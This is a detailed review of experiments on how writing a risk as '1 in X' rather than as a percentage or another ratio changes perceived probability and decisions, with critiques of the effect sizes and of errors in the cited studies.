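The example in the review's summary table is wrong. It contrasts a "1 in 10 chance" with a "1% chance", which is ten times smaller, so people would have good reason to worry more about the first. The third figure in the example, "10 in 100", shows that the percentage should be 10.

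*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), a newer study by other researchers, also found the effect. People saw the same risk in several formats, and "1 in x" gave a stronger impression of risk than "x in 100" or "x in 1,000". The researchers suspected that the gap shrinks for very small risks, because the formats seemed to give more similar impressions at 0.1 percent, the lowest chance tested.

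### Which figure to use

No newer meta-analysis seems to have combined all these experiments, so readers have to reconcile effect sizes of 0.63, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.19 themselves. The highest and lowest come from the same study and the same pool of participants, and the answer scale explains most of the difference between them. Sliders leave less room for an impression to affect the answer. A few extreme answers on a slider also increase the standard deviation, which makes the same difference between two averages count as a smaller effect.

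The three estimates from verbal scales differ less than they appear to. The 0.63 comes from only about 190 people, and its interval includes both of the others. The 0.42 includes the 2011 experiments, which probably overstated the effect, while the 0.36 includes one large experiment that found hardly any effect. The estimates come from separate groups of people, about 3,200 in total, so combining them is reasonable. Weighting each by its number of participants gives about 0.4, or slightly less without the 2011 experiments.

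When people rate a risk in words, the average effect is probably 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale and one point on an 11-point scale. Results from single experiments may range from about 0.1 to 0.9. When people answer with a number, the best estimate is about 0.2 standard deviations, and anything from 0.05 to 0.3 is plausible. In the 2018 scenarios, people's estimates of a 14 percent risk were about two percentage points higher when they read it as "1 in X".

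## "1 in 10" against "10 percent"

Nearly all the experiments so far compared "1 in X" with ratios such as "10 in 100". Their results carry over to percentages only if "10 percent" seems as large as "10 in 100". If "10 percent" seems smaller than "10 in 100", switching from "10 percent" to "1 in 10" should change people's judgements by more than those experiments suggest.

Only a few experiments have directly compared the 1-in-X format with percentages. Most found that a risk seems larger when written as "1 in X", but their results differ on how much larger, and on whether "10 percent" and "10 in 100" are interchangeable.

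### Five COVID-19 risks in four formats

The largest of these comparisons is one of several experiments that researchers at Cambridge ran online in the summer of 2020 and reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*. Participants, who matched the UK population in age and sex, imagined receiving a personal estimate of their risk of dying if they caught the virus. They rated five such estimates (0.1, 1, 5, 12 and 20 percent) in random order, using an unnumbered slider that ran from "very low risk" to "very high risk". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 0 to 100.

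The researchers randomly assigned each person one format for all five estimates. About 1,770 people took part in the main comparison, or about 440 per format. At every level of risk, the average rating was lowest for percentages, higher for "x in 100", higher still for "x in 1000" and highest for "1 in x". The table shows how far the ratings for each ratio format exceeded those for percentages at the four risks of 1 percent or more.

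| Format | A 5 percent risk | Average rise over the percentage | Range across the four risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in 100 | 5 in 100 | 10 or 11 points | 9.0 to 11.3 |
| x in 1000 | 50 in 1000 | 13 points | 10.8 to 16.5 |
| 1 in x | 1 in 20 | 30 points | 28.7 to 34.0 |

About a third of the 30-point gap is between the percentage and "x in 100", and the rest is between "x in 100" and "1 in x". If the groups were equal in size, the published test statistics imply a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. That makes the full gap about 1.1 standard deviations, two or three times the usual 1-in-X effect on a verbal scale.

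There is good reason to distrust that figure. A 1 percent risk is "1 in 100" in both the "x in 100" and "1 in x" formats, so those two groups must have read the same ratio, yet their average ratings differed by at least 17 points. At 0.1 percent, the "x in 1000" and "1 in x" groups both had "1 in 1000", and their ratings also differed significantly.

The rest of the series probably caused these differences, because the way the chance itself was written can't explain them. People in the "x in 100" group also saw 5, 12 and 20 in 100, which make a 1 look small, while people in the "1 in x" group saw a 1 every time. Much of the 30-point gap may therefore come from rating several risks in the same format, which someone who reads a single estimate in a newspaper doesn't do. Analyzing just each person's first rating would show how much of the gap remains, but it would leave only about 90 people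 for each combination of format and risk.

The researchers worried that someone who read "5%" might simply move the slider 5 percent of the way along, whatever their impression of the risk, which would lower the ratings for percentages. To check, they gave percentages to a fifth group who answered on an 11-point scale with the same labels. The results differed significantly only at 20 percent. This is only partly reassuring, because people can match a percentage to a point on an 11-point scale almost as easily. Ratings of the three smallest risks also varied less among people who read percentages than among the others, as they would if some people were matching the number rather than judging the risk.

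### Lotteries, immigration and side effects

Oudhoff and Timmermans (2015), in *The Effect of Different Graphical and Numerical Likelihood Formats on Perception*, used lotteries instead of diseases. Each of their 192 participants evaluated two sets of four lotteries, with the chances given in one of three formats. Pighin and colleagues illustrate the formats with "1 in 27", "37 in 1000" and "3.7%". On a scale from 1 to 9, perceived probability averaged 4.38 for the 1-in-X format, 3.30 for the other ratios and 3.31 for percentages.

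The gap of about one point is statistically significant. The stated chance was a chance of winning, so "1 in X" can seem larger even when the outcome isn't frightening. The 1-in-X format also made people more willing to play, and they processed it fastest, in 5.65 seconds on average compared with 6.50 for percentages. As in the COVID-19 experiment, each person judged several chances in one format, so judging them in a series may have contributed to the gap.

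In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge a change in a proportion over time. In 2019 they surveyed a random sample of adults in the Italian city of Trento, of whom 27 percent responded. Half the respondents read that the rate of foreign immigrants had risen from "1 per 40 inhabitants" in 2001 to "1 per 15 inhabitants" in 2011. The other half read that it had risen from 2.5 to 6.6 percent. Everyone then rated the increase on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high".

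Of the 277 people who read the ratios, 212 (77 percent) judged the increase to be "high" or "very high", compared with 139 of the 257 (54 percent) who read the percentages. The difference persisted when the researchers controlled for numeracy, attitudes to immigration and several other traits.

Dickson and colleagues counted "high" and "very high" together because that cutoff gave the largest effect. Choosing a cutoff this way usually exaggerates a result, but it matters little here because the paper gives the full distribution of answers. Scoring the answers from 1 to 5 gives averages of 4.03 for the ratios and 3.61 for the percentages, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations that doesn't depend on a cutoff.

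That is close to the usual effect for ratings in words, but here people judged the size of a change. The second number of the ratio fell by 25, while the percentage rose by only 4.1 points. The researchers had predicted their result from this contrast, which would not arise with a single chance of "1 in 15".

In the newest experiment, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) asked 244 people about four fictional medicines, each with one possible side effect. Half of the participants read its chance as a ratio, such as "1 in 10", and half as a percentage. Within each half, some read the chance that the side effect would occur and others the chance that it would not, such as "9 in 10" or "90%". Participants then estimated their own risk of the side effect, from 0 to 100 percent, after a reminder that the stated chance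 was an average and that individual risks vary.

People who read ratios expected a higher risk for three of the four medicines. The effect sizes here are calculated from the published test statistics:

| Side effect | Stated chance | Effect size, ratios against percentages | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever from a flu vaccine | 10% | 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Palpitations from an antidepressant | 1% | 0.56 | < 0.001 |
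| Dizziness from a painkiller | 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Headache from a diarrhoea medicine | 0.01% | 0.07 | 0.59 |

The first row is the closest to a direct test of "1 in 10" against "10 percent", but its figure of 0.60 combines people who read "1 in 10" with people who read "9 in 10 chance of not occurring", which isn't in the 1-in-X format. If a ratio simply made the event it describes seem more likely, "9 in 10" should have made people more confident of avoiding the fever and lowered their estimates. Kube and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect depended on whether the number described getting the fever or avoiding it, but with about 60 people in each of the four groups, they could have missed such a difference.

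Conversion errors may explain part of the result. Participants had to answer in percentages, so anyone who had read "10%" could repeat the figure, while the others had to convert theirs. As with the 2018 sliders, mistakes would mostly raise the average. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the 1-in-X effect than its p-values suggest.

In two further experiments, Kube and colleagues tested whether the wording affects what people feel. They gave 179 people in one experiment and 110 in the other a cream with no active ingredient, described it as a painkiller, and named itching as a possible side effect. Only 11 and 17 percent, respectively, reported any itch, and the wording made no significant difference. In the second experiment, people who were not told about itching reported it about as often. Since the warning itself had no apparent effect, the experiments could hardly have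 detected an effect of its wording.

### Whether "10 percent" differs from "10 in 100"

Ancker and colleagues concluded in their systematic review that people perceive a chance as equally large whether it is written as a percentage or as a rate such as "10 in 100". Five findings showed no significant difference in perceived probability between the two forms. In a sixth, people perceived the rates as smaller, but the rates appeared in running text and the percentages in a table, which may explain the difference. The review graded the evidence as strong.

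According to the summary table's guidance on this comparison, neither perceptions nor feelings change between "1 in X" and percentages. This contradicts the row above it, and "1 in X" is evidently a slip for rates such as "10 in 100". The claim about feelings is also unsupported, because none of the six findings measured worry or any other feeling.

Oudhoff and Timmermans's averages of 3.30 and 3.31 support the review. In the COVID-19 experiment, however, ratings were about 10 points higher for "x in 100" than for the percentage, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Two other experiments in the same paper found a gap between percentages and "x in 1000". In one, participants saw a 12 percent risk marked on a visual scale. The average rating was 36.2 out of 100 for "12%" and 43.3 for "120 out of 1000", a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Worry did not differ significantly (p = 0.06).

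Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judge whether a patient will harm someone after leaving hospital. They sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional academy and got 409 back. The clinicians judged a patient to be much more dangerous when they read the risk as "2 out of 10" than when they read it as "20%". Neither ratio bias nor the 1-in-X effect, as usually defined, explains this, because "2 out of 10" has small numbers and doesn't start with 1.

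They also reported that clinicians who had themselves put a patient's chance at "10 out of 100" rated that patient as a higher risk than clinicians who had put a patient's chance at "10%". This is weak evidence that the wording changed how risky the patient seemed, because clinicians gave lower chances on average when they answered with ratios. A patient given "10 out of 100" was therefore probably more worrying to begin with than one given "10%", and would have been rated a higher risk even if the two expressions felt the same.

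The Cambridge researchers found the same pattern in members of the public. About 2,260 people read descriptions of five fictional people and estimated each one's chance of dying from COVID-19. Their estimates were highest when they typed a percentage, lower when they typed a number out of 100, and lowest for a number out of 1,000. This may be because a ratio feels bigger than a percentage, so a smaller number is enough to express the same fear. But people may also favour small numbers whatever the total, which would produce the same order even if the formats felt the same.

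Several things could explain the conflict with the review:

- The review's scope and cutoff date exclude the forensic clinicians and the COVID-19 experiments, so its grade takes no account of the main evidence against it.
- Some of the samples may have been too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, an experiment needs nearly 130 people per format. Oudhoff and Timmermans had about 64.
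- The wording may differ in more than the number. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, summarises the earlier formats as "20 out of 100 patients" and "20% likely". The first mentions a group of patients and the second does not, which is a separate matter from the number format.
- A number has more influence when readers have little else to go on.

The last of these has some direct support. In another of the COVID-19 experiments, one group of about 185 people saw only a number, and rated "x in 1000" higher than the equivalent percentage at all five levels of risk. When other participants also saw the average risks for men of different ages, the gap was significant only for a risk of 1 percent. When the number came with a fitting description of the person at risk, there was no significant gap. Descriptions could even outweigh the numbers, as a 0.1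 percent risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition seemed higher than a 20 percent risk for a healthy man of 30.

The mention of a group can't be the whole explanation, because the sentences in that experiment differed only in the number. The unmarked slider may be part of it, since it prompts people to measure off a percentage but not a ratio. Most plausibly, "10 in 100" seems slightly larger than "10 percent" when people see only the number, and about the same when they have other information. The size of that difference is uncertain and could be zero.

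### Very small chances and large ones

The gap between "1 in X" and percentages may shrink as the chance gets very small. In the COVID-19 experiment with four formats, the format accounted for 12 to 17 percent of the variation in ratings when the risk was between 1 and 20 percent, but only 6 percent when the risk was 0.1 percent. The effect sizes Kube and colleagues found also fell with the stated chance, from 0.60 at 10 percent to almost nothing at 0.01 percent.

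The answer scales could explain both results. Ratings of a 0.1 percent risk cluster at the bottom of a slider, where the formats have less room to differ. The problem is worse in the side-effect experiment, which accepted only whole percentages. Someone who thought their risk of a headache was 0.05 percent, five times the stated chance, had to answer 0 or 1. Kube and colleagues acknowledged this limitation for the two smallest chances. They also used a different medicine for each chance, so the chance was not the only thing that changed.

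When "1 in X" is compared with other ratios instead of percentages, the effect shows little sign of shrinking at very small chances. The malaria experiments of 2011, which used a verbal scale, found some of the largest effects on record at a chance of 0.5 percent. Pighin and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people were less willing to holiday in a country where "1 in 3811" people had COVID-19 than in one where "26 out of 100,000" had it, though both rates are about 0.026 percent. That experiment measured intentions instead of perceived probability. To find out whether the effect shrinks when the comparison is with percentages, researchers would need to test one hazard at several very small chances, using a verbal scale or one that accepts decimals.

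The largest chance in the COVID-19 and side-effect experiments was 20 percent. In 2018, Sirota and colleagues tested chances up to 33 percent, but they had no percentage group, so any claim about how "1 in 3" compares with "33 percent" is an extrapolation.

For probabilities between 1 and 20 percent, there is fairly good evidence that "1 in X" seems larger than the equivalent percentage. Different teams have found this effect for deaths from a virus, lottery wins, side effects and a rise in immigration. The main exception in Ancker and colleagues' review is the paper by Wu and colleagues, which found the effect only under some conditions when comparing "1 in X" with percentages.

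The size of the gap between "1 in 10" and "10 percent" is less certain. Apart from the one finding that confounded format with layout, nothing here suggests that "10 percent" seems larger than "10 in 100", so the gap should be at least as large as the 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations that separate "1 in X" from other ratios on verbal scales. It could be somewhat larger for a number without context, but for a single estimate that a person reads once, it is probably smaller than the 30 points on the COVID-19 slider.

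## Comparing two risks side by side

In most 1-in-X experiments, each person sees a probability in only one format. The older research that identified ratio bias, the preference for the ratio with the larger numbers, let people compare two ratios.

### Jelly beans and marbles

In 1992 the psychologists Kirkpatrick and Epstein offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from one of two trays. The small tray held 10 beans, one of them red, and the large tray held 100, of which 10 were red. The chance of winning was the same, but people tended to favour the large tray. Kirkpatrick and Epstein also set a prize of $8 and charged 10 cents to draw from the large tray, which cut its average return from 80 cents to 70. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007) report in *Innumeracy and incentives* that a substantial fraction of people still chose it.

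Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, went further by making the larger bowl the worse bet. Participants won $1 whenever they drew a red bean. When the small bowl had 1 red bean in 10 and the large bowl had 9 in 100, 61 percent chose the large bowl. When the large bowl had only 7 red beans, 40 percent still chose it. They said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The pattern was similar but weaker when a red bean meant losing $1, so ratio bias may be smaller for bad outcomes, the kind that matter in risk communication.

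These shares probably overstate the bias. Someone who chooses carelessly will pick the large bowl about half the time, so a 40 percent share could include many careless choices. To separate bias from carelessness, researchers also need trials in which the large bowl is the better bet.

Dale and colleagues ran such trials on a computer with about 170 college students, who each made 300 choices between an urn of 10 marbles and one of 100. The large urn's chance of a red marble was 1 to 3 percentage points lower than the small urn's in about half of the rounds, and 1 to 3 points higher in the rest. Students chose correctly 59.0 percent of the time when the small urn was better and 75.5 percent of the time when the large urn was better.

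Students chose the large urn in 41 percent of the rounds where it was worse and 75.5 percent of those where it was better, or about 58 percent overall. With no preference for large urns, they would have chosen it in 50 percent. If the preference raised errors in the first kind of round as much as it lowered them in the second, it accounts for about 8 of the 41 percentage points, and ordinary mistakes account for the other 33. So ratio bias exists, but it did not cause most of the bad choices in this experiment. The preference also weakened between the first and second halves of the session.

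### A death rate of 12.86 percent against one of 24.14 percent

The best-known example of ratio bias in judgements of risk comes from Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*. (Yamagishi is a different researcher from Yamaguchi, who studied shared risks.) Participants rated the riskiness of 11 well-known causes of death. With each cause they read a number of deaths, which Yamagishi had taken from other people's guesses in an earlier study, so these were not real death rates. For cancer there were four versions:

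| Death rate | Deaths out of 100 | Deaths out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.86% | 12.86 | 1,286 |
| 24.14% | 24.14 | 2,414 |

Participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when they read that it "kills 24.14 out of 100 people", although the second rate is nearly twice the first. The results were similar for the other ten causes of death, and a second experiment showed the same trend.

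The layout of the questionnaire may explain a good part of this. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, point out that it listed the deaths for each cause separately but gave the total only once, in the opening instructions. Someone halfway down the list saw "1,286" or "24.14" and had to remember what the number was out of. Pighin and colleagues (2011) raised the same objection to this study and to another that had partly supported it. Participants may have lost track of the total rather than read "1,286 out of 10,000" in full and misjudged it.

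### What denominator neglect predicts

The usual explanation for both the jelly beans and the death rates is denominator neglect, or giving too little weight to the second number. Reyna and Brainerd, whose work Price and Matthews cite, trace it to a general difficulty in reasoning about a group and a part of that group together, such as all the beans and the red ones, or a population and the people in it who die. If the smaller group is also easier to remember or picture, people base their judgement mainly on that group.

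A simple formula shows how much neglect each result would require. Suppose that a ratio of n in N makes an impression of size

n / Nʷ

where w is the weight a person gives to the second number. At w = 1 the impression matches the true chance, and at w = 0 the person ignores the second number completely. For each comparison, there is a value of w below which the ratio with the larger numbers seems bigger:

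| Comparison | Larger numbers seem bigger if w is below |
|---|---|
| 10 in 100 against 1 in 10 | 1.00 |
| 9 in 100 against 1 in 10 | 0.95 |
| 1,286 in 10,000 against 24.14 in 100 | 0.86 |
| 7 in 100 against 1 in 10 | 0.85 |

When two ratios are equal, any neglect of the second number makes the ratio with larger numbers seem bigger. At w = 0.9, "10 in 100" would seem about 26 percent larger than "1 in 10". The formula produces the 1-in-X effect only if w is greater than 1, which means that people give the second number too much weight. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that the two effects conflict, because the same person's w can't be both below and above 1 unless it depends on the situation.

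### One ratio at a time, or two

Researchers usually reconcile the two findings by saying that ratio bias appears in joint evaluation and the 1-in-X effect in separate evaluation. This fits the jelly bean experiment, where people had to compare the trays to choose one, and the 2011 result for "1 in 200". One plausible reason is that, as Denes-Raj and Epstein suggested, people find the first numbers of two ratios easier to compare than the second numbers, so the first numbers may count for more in a direct choice.

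Yamagishi's experiment is harder to classify. Participants showed a strong ratio bias even though they rated each cause of death on its own and did not choose between two versions of the same rate. But according to Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to Make a Risk Seem Riskier*, the evaluations were not fully separate, because each person rated some figures out of 100 and others out of 10,000.

Price and Matthews proposed that the result depends on which of the two numbers draws more attention. In their fourth experiment, 88 students in California imagined eating at a restaurant where the food contained harmful bacteria, or living in a neighbourhood with a carcinogen in the water. Each scenario gave the chance of falling ill as 10 or 30 percent and the number of people exposed as 10, 100 or 1,000. The students rated their "gut feeling" about their own chance of falling ill on an 11-point scale.

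The students were in three groups, which differed in what they read besides the percentage:

| Information about the people | Rating as the number exposed rose |
|---|---|
| Number exposed only | Fell |
| Number exposed and number expected to fall ill | No significant change (p = 0.53) |
| Number expected to fall ill only, with "several" exposed | Rose |

All the students rated one scenario at a time, so the difference between joint and separate evaluation can't explain why the direction changed. The students who read only how many people would fall ill showed the same bias as Yamagishi's participants, who similarly saw a number of deaths but no total. The groups had only about 30 students each, but the difference between them was large (p < 0.001).

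Other research suggests that ratio bias weakens when people can see the total. Price and Matthews describe studies by Stone and colleagues on how much extra people would pay for a toothpaste that lowered their risk of gum disease. People would pay much more for the safer toothpaste when a bar graph showed only the number of people who would get the disease with each brand. When the bars also showed everyone who used each brand, the extra amount was much smaller, about the same as when people read the risks as probabilities. People compared two risks with both graphs, so comparison alone does not guarantee a strong ratio bias.

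Bonner and Newell got a less favourable result. They described deaths from cancer in Australia as 100 per day or 36,500 per year, which is the same rate, and most people rated the yearly figure as riskier. They also tried to shift attention by starting some sentences with the number of deaths and others with the period, but this made no difference. Word order is a weak way to direct attention, though, and Price and Matthews suggest that "every day" and "every year" don't make it clear that one period is 365 times as long as the other.

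Attention explains Yamagishi's result well, but it does not readily explain the 1-in-X effect, because "1 in 200" shows both numbers, just as "5 in 1,000" does. Price and Matthews found neither bias when they gave students both numbers. Their third experiment used lotteries in which, for example, 1 of 10, 10 of 100 or 100 of 1,000 people would win or lose $50, and the students' ratings did not change reliably with the size of the group (p = 0.64). However, only 38 students gave usable answers, and each rated the whole series, so they may have tried to answer consistently.

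Whether people evaluate risks jointly or separately therefore helps predict which bias tends to appear, but does not fully explain it. In 2023, Pighin and colleagues wrote that researchers had still not identified the precise conditions under which one or the other prevails.

### A falling risk and two charity campaigns

When people compare two formats side by side, the one with larger numbers does not always have the stronger effect. Suk, Hwang and Jeong (2022), in *The 1-in-X effect in perceptions of risk likelihood differences*, found a case where the 1-in-X format did. In the experiment, as Pighin and colleagues describe it, participants read that a charity was launching two campaigns to provide treatment, each for a different illness. One would reduce the death rate "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". Participants then chose a campaign and gave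 it part of the money they had earned earlier in the study.

The two reductions are equal apart from rounding, at about 40 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. More participants chose the campaign with the 1-in-X ratios, and it received larger donations on average.

Suk and colleagues attribute this to which number in the ratio changes. In the 1-in-X format, the first number stays at 1 and the second rises from 181 to 667, an increase of 486. In the other format, the second number stays at 10,000 and the first falls from 55 to 15, a decrease of only 40. Someone who judges an improvement by how far the numbers move will think the campaign described in the 1-in-X format achieves much more.

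The 40 is a real quantity, the number of deaths prevented per 10,000 people. The 486 does not count anything. To get the actual reduction from it, a reader has to divide by the product of the two second numbers:

1/181 − 1/667 = (667 − 181) / (181 × 667) = 486 / 120,727 ≈ 0.004

Few people will convert 1-in-X risks to a common denominator in their heads, and without that step the change in the second number can be very misleading. A fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 raises the second number by 10 and prevents 500 deaths per 10,000 people. A fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 raises it by 1,000 and prevents 5. The format can therefore make progress look most impressive where the risk was already small.

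Donors would avoid the problem if they divided one figure by the other, because the death rate falls to a little over a quarter of its original level in both campaigns. Their preference suggests that at least some of them looked at differences instead.

The 1-in-X effect as defined so far concerns how large a single chance seems, so this is a different effect, despite the paper's title. Pighin and colleagues make the same point, since a person who reads only "1 in 181" sees no change. The ordinary effect may still have contributed. If "1 in 181" seems like a higher death rate than "55 in 10,000", the first illness would seem more urgent, and people might therefore give more. Asking participants to judge the starting rate and the reduction separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

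The changing second number may also matter when people see only one format, as they did in the Trento survey on immigration. People in that survey also had to judge how far apart two chances were.

### Telling which risk is greater

A reader has to know which of two risks is greater before judging how far apart they are. One might expect the 1-in-X format to cause mistakes here too, because a larger X means a smaller risk. Anyone who goes by the larger number will judge "1 in 250" to be a greater risk than "1 in 100".

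The evidence that people make this mistake more often with 1-in-X ratios is weaker than the argument suggests. In their review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found four experimental results on the question. In two of them, both of high credibility, people were better at identifying the larger risk with rates that shared a denominator than with 1-in-X ratios. The other two showed no difference between 1-in-X ratios and rates. The review graded the evidence as weak, and even that grade may be too high, because its rules require at least a small majority of significant results.

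One of the results that showed no difference comes from a 2008 study by Cuite and colleagues, which other researchers often cite against the 1-in-X format. Cuite and colleagues also found that people identified the larger risk more accurately from 1-in-X ratios than from percentages, which is surprising because the larger percentage is always the larger risk. Pighin and colleagues cite the study for the claim that the format is hard to compute with, which is a different skill from identifying the larger risk. A person can see that 1 in 100 is more than 1 in 250 without being able to calculate the difference.

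Two other results in the review suggest that mixing ratios is a problem in any format. Stone and colleagues asked people to rank events from least to most common. People did best when all the rates had the same second number and poorly when the second numbers differed, and an icon array did not help. Nagle and colleagues found that people were best at picking the higher or lower of two chances when both were in the same format. Each is a single result, so neither is strong evidence, but both favour writing risks that readers will compare in the same form, as "10 in 1,000" and "4 in 1,000" or as 1 percent and 0.4 percent, rather than as "1 in 100" and "0.4 percent".

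## From judgment to choice

A format can make a risk seem larger without changing what people do about it. A traveler who rates the chance of catching malaria as 5 instead of 4 on a seven-point scale may still take the trip. Most of the evidence on decisions comes from hypothetical choices about trips and treatments, and a smaller part comes from choices with real money.

### Imagined trips and prescriptions

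In the 2018 experiments with five answer scales, participants rated the chance of catching each disease and then rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they were to cancel the trip. Those who read "1 in X" were slightly more inclined to cancel. The difference was significant in only two of the five groups, but Sirota and colleagues combined all five and found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29).

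The groups whose ratings changed most were not always the ones whose plans changed most. Among people who used the 0-to-100 slider on the next screen, the format had a significant effect on ratings (0.35) and hardly any on cancelling (0.09, calculated from the published test statistic). Among those who used the 0-to-286 slider on the next screen, the effect was smaller on ratings (0.16) than on cancelling (0.31). With fewer than 200 people in each group, a mismatch like this can easily arise by chance. Still, it means the 2018 data don't show very clearly that plans follow from ratings.

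Sirota and colleagues called this result a proof of concept because participants answered on a six-point scale, whereas a traveller has to decide whether to go or stay at home. All participants had also just rated the probability, which may have led them to give it more weight than they otherwise would.

Sirota and Juanchich dealt with both problems in 2019. Their 1,912 participants answered yes or no, and in the first two experiments half the participants decided before rating the risk. In the first experiment, they said whether they would cancel the trip to Kenya. In the other two, they said whether they would regularly take prednisolone, a steroid their doctor had suggested for arthritis, given its chance of causing depression or hallucinations.

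| Decision | Formats | 1-in-X | N-in-NX | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the trip (experiment 1) | 1 in 13; 10 in 130 | 39.3% | 30.8% | 1.45 | 0.03 |
| Refuse the steroid (experiment 2) | 1 in 20; 5 in 100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 1.61 | 0.004 |
| Refuse the steroid (experiment 3) | 1 in 20; 10 in 200 | 57.6% | 56.6% | 1.04 | 0.80 |

The odds of cancelling are the share who cancel divided by the share who don't. With "1 in 13" they were 39.3 to 60.7, or 0.65, and with "10 in 130" they were 0.45. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 1.45. A ratio of 1 would mean the format made no difference. The pooled odds ratio for all three experiments was 1.32, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.59.

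The effect was slightly, but not significantly, larger among people who decided before rating the risk, so the rating question did not cause it.

Experiment 3 had also found the smallest effect on perceived probability, which is consistent with its weak result for decisions. Sirota and Juanchich had put the decision on a separate page to see whether the effect would last when people relied on memory. But the question in their published materials repeats the ratio, so participants had little need to remember it.

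### Twelve extra decisions in 100, or seven

To judge the practical significance of the effect, Sirota and Juanchich counted how many more people chose to avoid the risk. With the 1-in-X format, 537 of 961 people did, compared with 414 of 951 with the other format, a difference of about 12 people per 100.

The figure of 537 appears to be a mistake. The gaps in the three experiments were 8.5, 11.8 and 1.0 points, which cannot average 12 when the groups are of roughly equal size. The figure of 414 agrees with the published percentages, but they imply about 484 people in the 1-in-X groups, not 537. With 484, the difference would be about 7 per 100 and the odds ratio would be 1.32, which matches the pooled estimate. A smaller mistake is that the paper gives the odds of avoiding the risk as 24 percent higher with "1 in X", when an odds ratio of 1.32 means 32 percent higher.

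Even seven decisions in 100 would add up, because doctors and health websites use the 1-in-X format so often. Sirota and Juanchich argue that health communicators who want to be accurate should prefer N-in-NX ratios, since changing the format costs practically nothing. Their argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on the larger figure.

The extra decisions should not be described as safer, though, because someone who refuses prednisolone avoids its side effects but leaves the arthritis untreated. The format made people more likely to avoid the risk that was given as a number, and they had no comparable number for the risk of the alternative.

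Sirota and Juanchich also examined whether the format changed decisions by changing perceived probability. When they controlled for perceived probability, the coefficient for the format's effect on the decision fell from 0.37 to 0.01 in experiment 1 and from 0.47 to 0.13 in experiment 2. They concluded that perceived probability accounts for the whole effect. But half of the participants rated the risk after deciding, and someone who has just cancelled a holiday has a reason to rate the risk as high to justify that decision. As in the 2011 analysis of worry, the researchers did not vary perceived probability independently of the format to test whether decisions would change.

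Age and gender made no reliable difference to the effect on decisions, but education may have. In experiment 3, the format influenced people with less education more (p = 0.04), while the results for more educated people tended in the opposite direction. Sirota and Juanchich treated this as an exception because the corresponding tests in the first two experiments were not significant. But those tests pointed in the same direction, and combining all three gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is only suggestive, since three traits were tested.

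### Infection rates and lottery tickets

During the pandemic, Savadori, Tokarchuk and colleagues (2023) asked 1,219 people in two experiments about travelling to a destination with COVID-19 (*The impact of infection risk communication format on tourism travel intentions*). Participants read the infection rate as raw numbers, a percentage, an N-in-NX ratio or a 1-in-X ratio. "1 in 3811" put people off more than "26 out of 100,000" did. Percentages made them more willing to go than either ratio did.

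Few studies of decisions include percentages, and this one suggests that the gap between "1 in X" and a percentage is wider than the gap between "1 in X" and another ratio. But a rate this low looks odd as a percentage (about 0.026), and people may dismiss a number that starts with zero, which "10 percent" does not. The rate also described the people at the destination, so participants had to work out for themselves what it meant for a visitor.

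Priolo, Vacondio and colleagues (2023) reported a less clear-cut result in *The influence of COVID-19 Mortality Rate Formats on Emotional Reactions, Risk perception*. They gave 604 Italians the death rate from COVID-19 in one of six formats, including "1 in X", and asked about their intentions to protect themselves. The format they call "probability" stood out, producing weaker emotions than all the others. The formats influenced intentions indirectly, through emotions and then through perceived risk. People who felt more at risk intended to do more to protect themselves, but those whose considered estimate of their risk was higher intended to do less. If that last finding is right, a format that raises people's considered estimate of a risk won't necessarily make them more careful.

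In Oudhoff and Timmermans's lottery experiment, stating the chance of winning in the 1-in-X format encouraged people to play, whereas the same format made people more cautious in the travel and steroid scenarios. Unlike a general increase in anxiety, a chance that seems larger can explain both results.

All of these people answered hypothetical questions about what they would do. The experiment by Suk and colleagues on two charity campaigns involved real donations, but its participants compared both formats side by side.

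### A real pound to lose

In 2023, Pighin and colleagues tested the format on choices with real money. They recruited 1,039 British participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and ran eight studies of about 130 people each. Participants earned 20 pence for a task of about two minutes and received another £1 at the start. They then chose between losing a few pence of that pound for certain and entering a lottery with a 5 percent chance of losing all of it. Half of the participants saw the lottery's risk as "1 in 20", and the other half saw it as "5 in 100". A computer ran the lottery at the stated odds, and everyone was paid accordingly.

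The expected loss from the lottery is the chance of losing multiplied by the amount:

0.05 × 100 pence = 5 pence

In studies 1 to 3, the certain loss was 5 pence, the same as the lottery's average loss. Both options left 95 pence on average, so someone who cared only about the average outcome would have been indifferent. The certain loss was 6 pence in study 4a and 7 pence in study 4b, which made the lottery better on average by 1 and 2 pence respectively.

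| Study | Description of the lottery | Certain loss | Chose lottery, "1 in 20" | Chose lottery, "5 in 100" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Chance only | 5p | 52% | 68% | 0.07 |
| 1b | Chance only | 5p | 60% | 75% | 0.06 |
| 2a | Tickets in a bowl | 5p | 44% | 62% | 0.04 |
| 2b | Tickets in a bowl | 5p | 29% | 46% | 0.05 |
| 3a | Tickets in a bowl, with picture | 5p | 66% | 69% | 0.74 |
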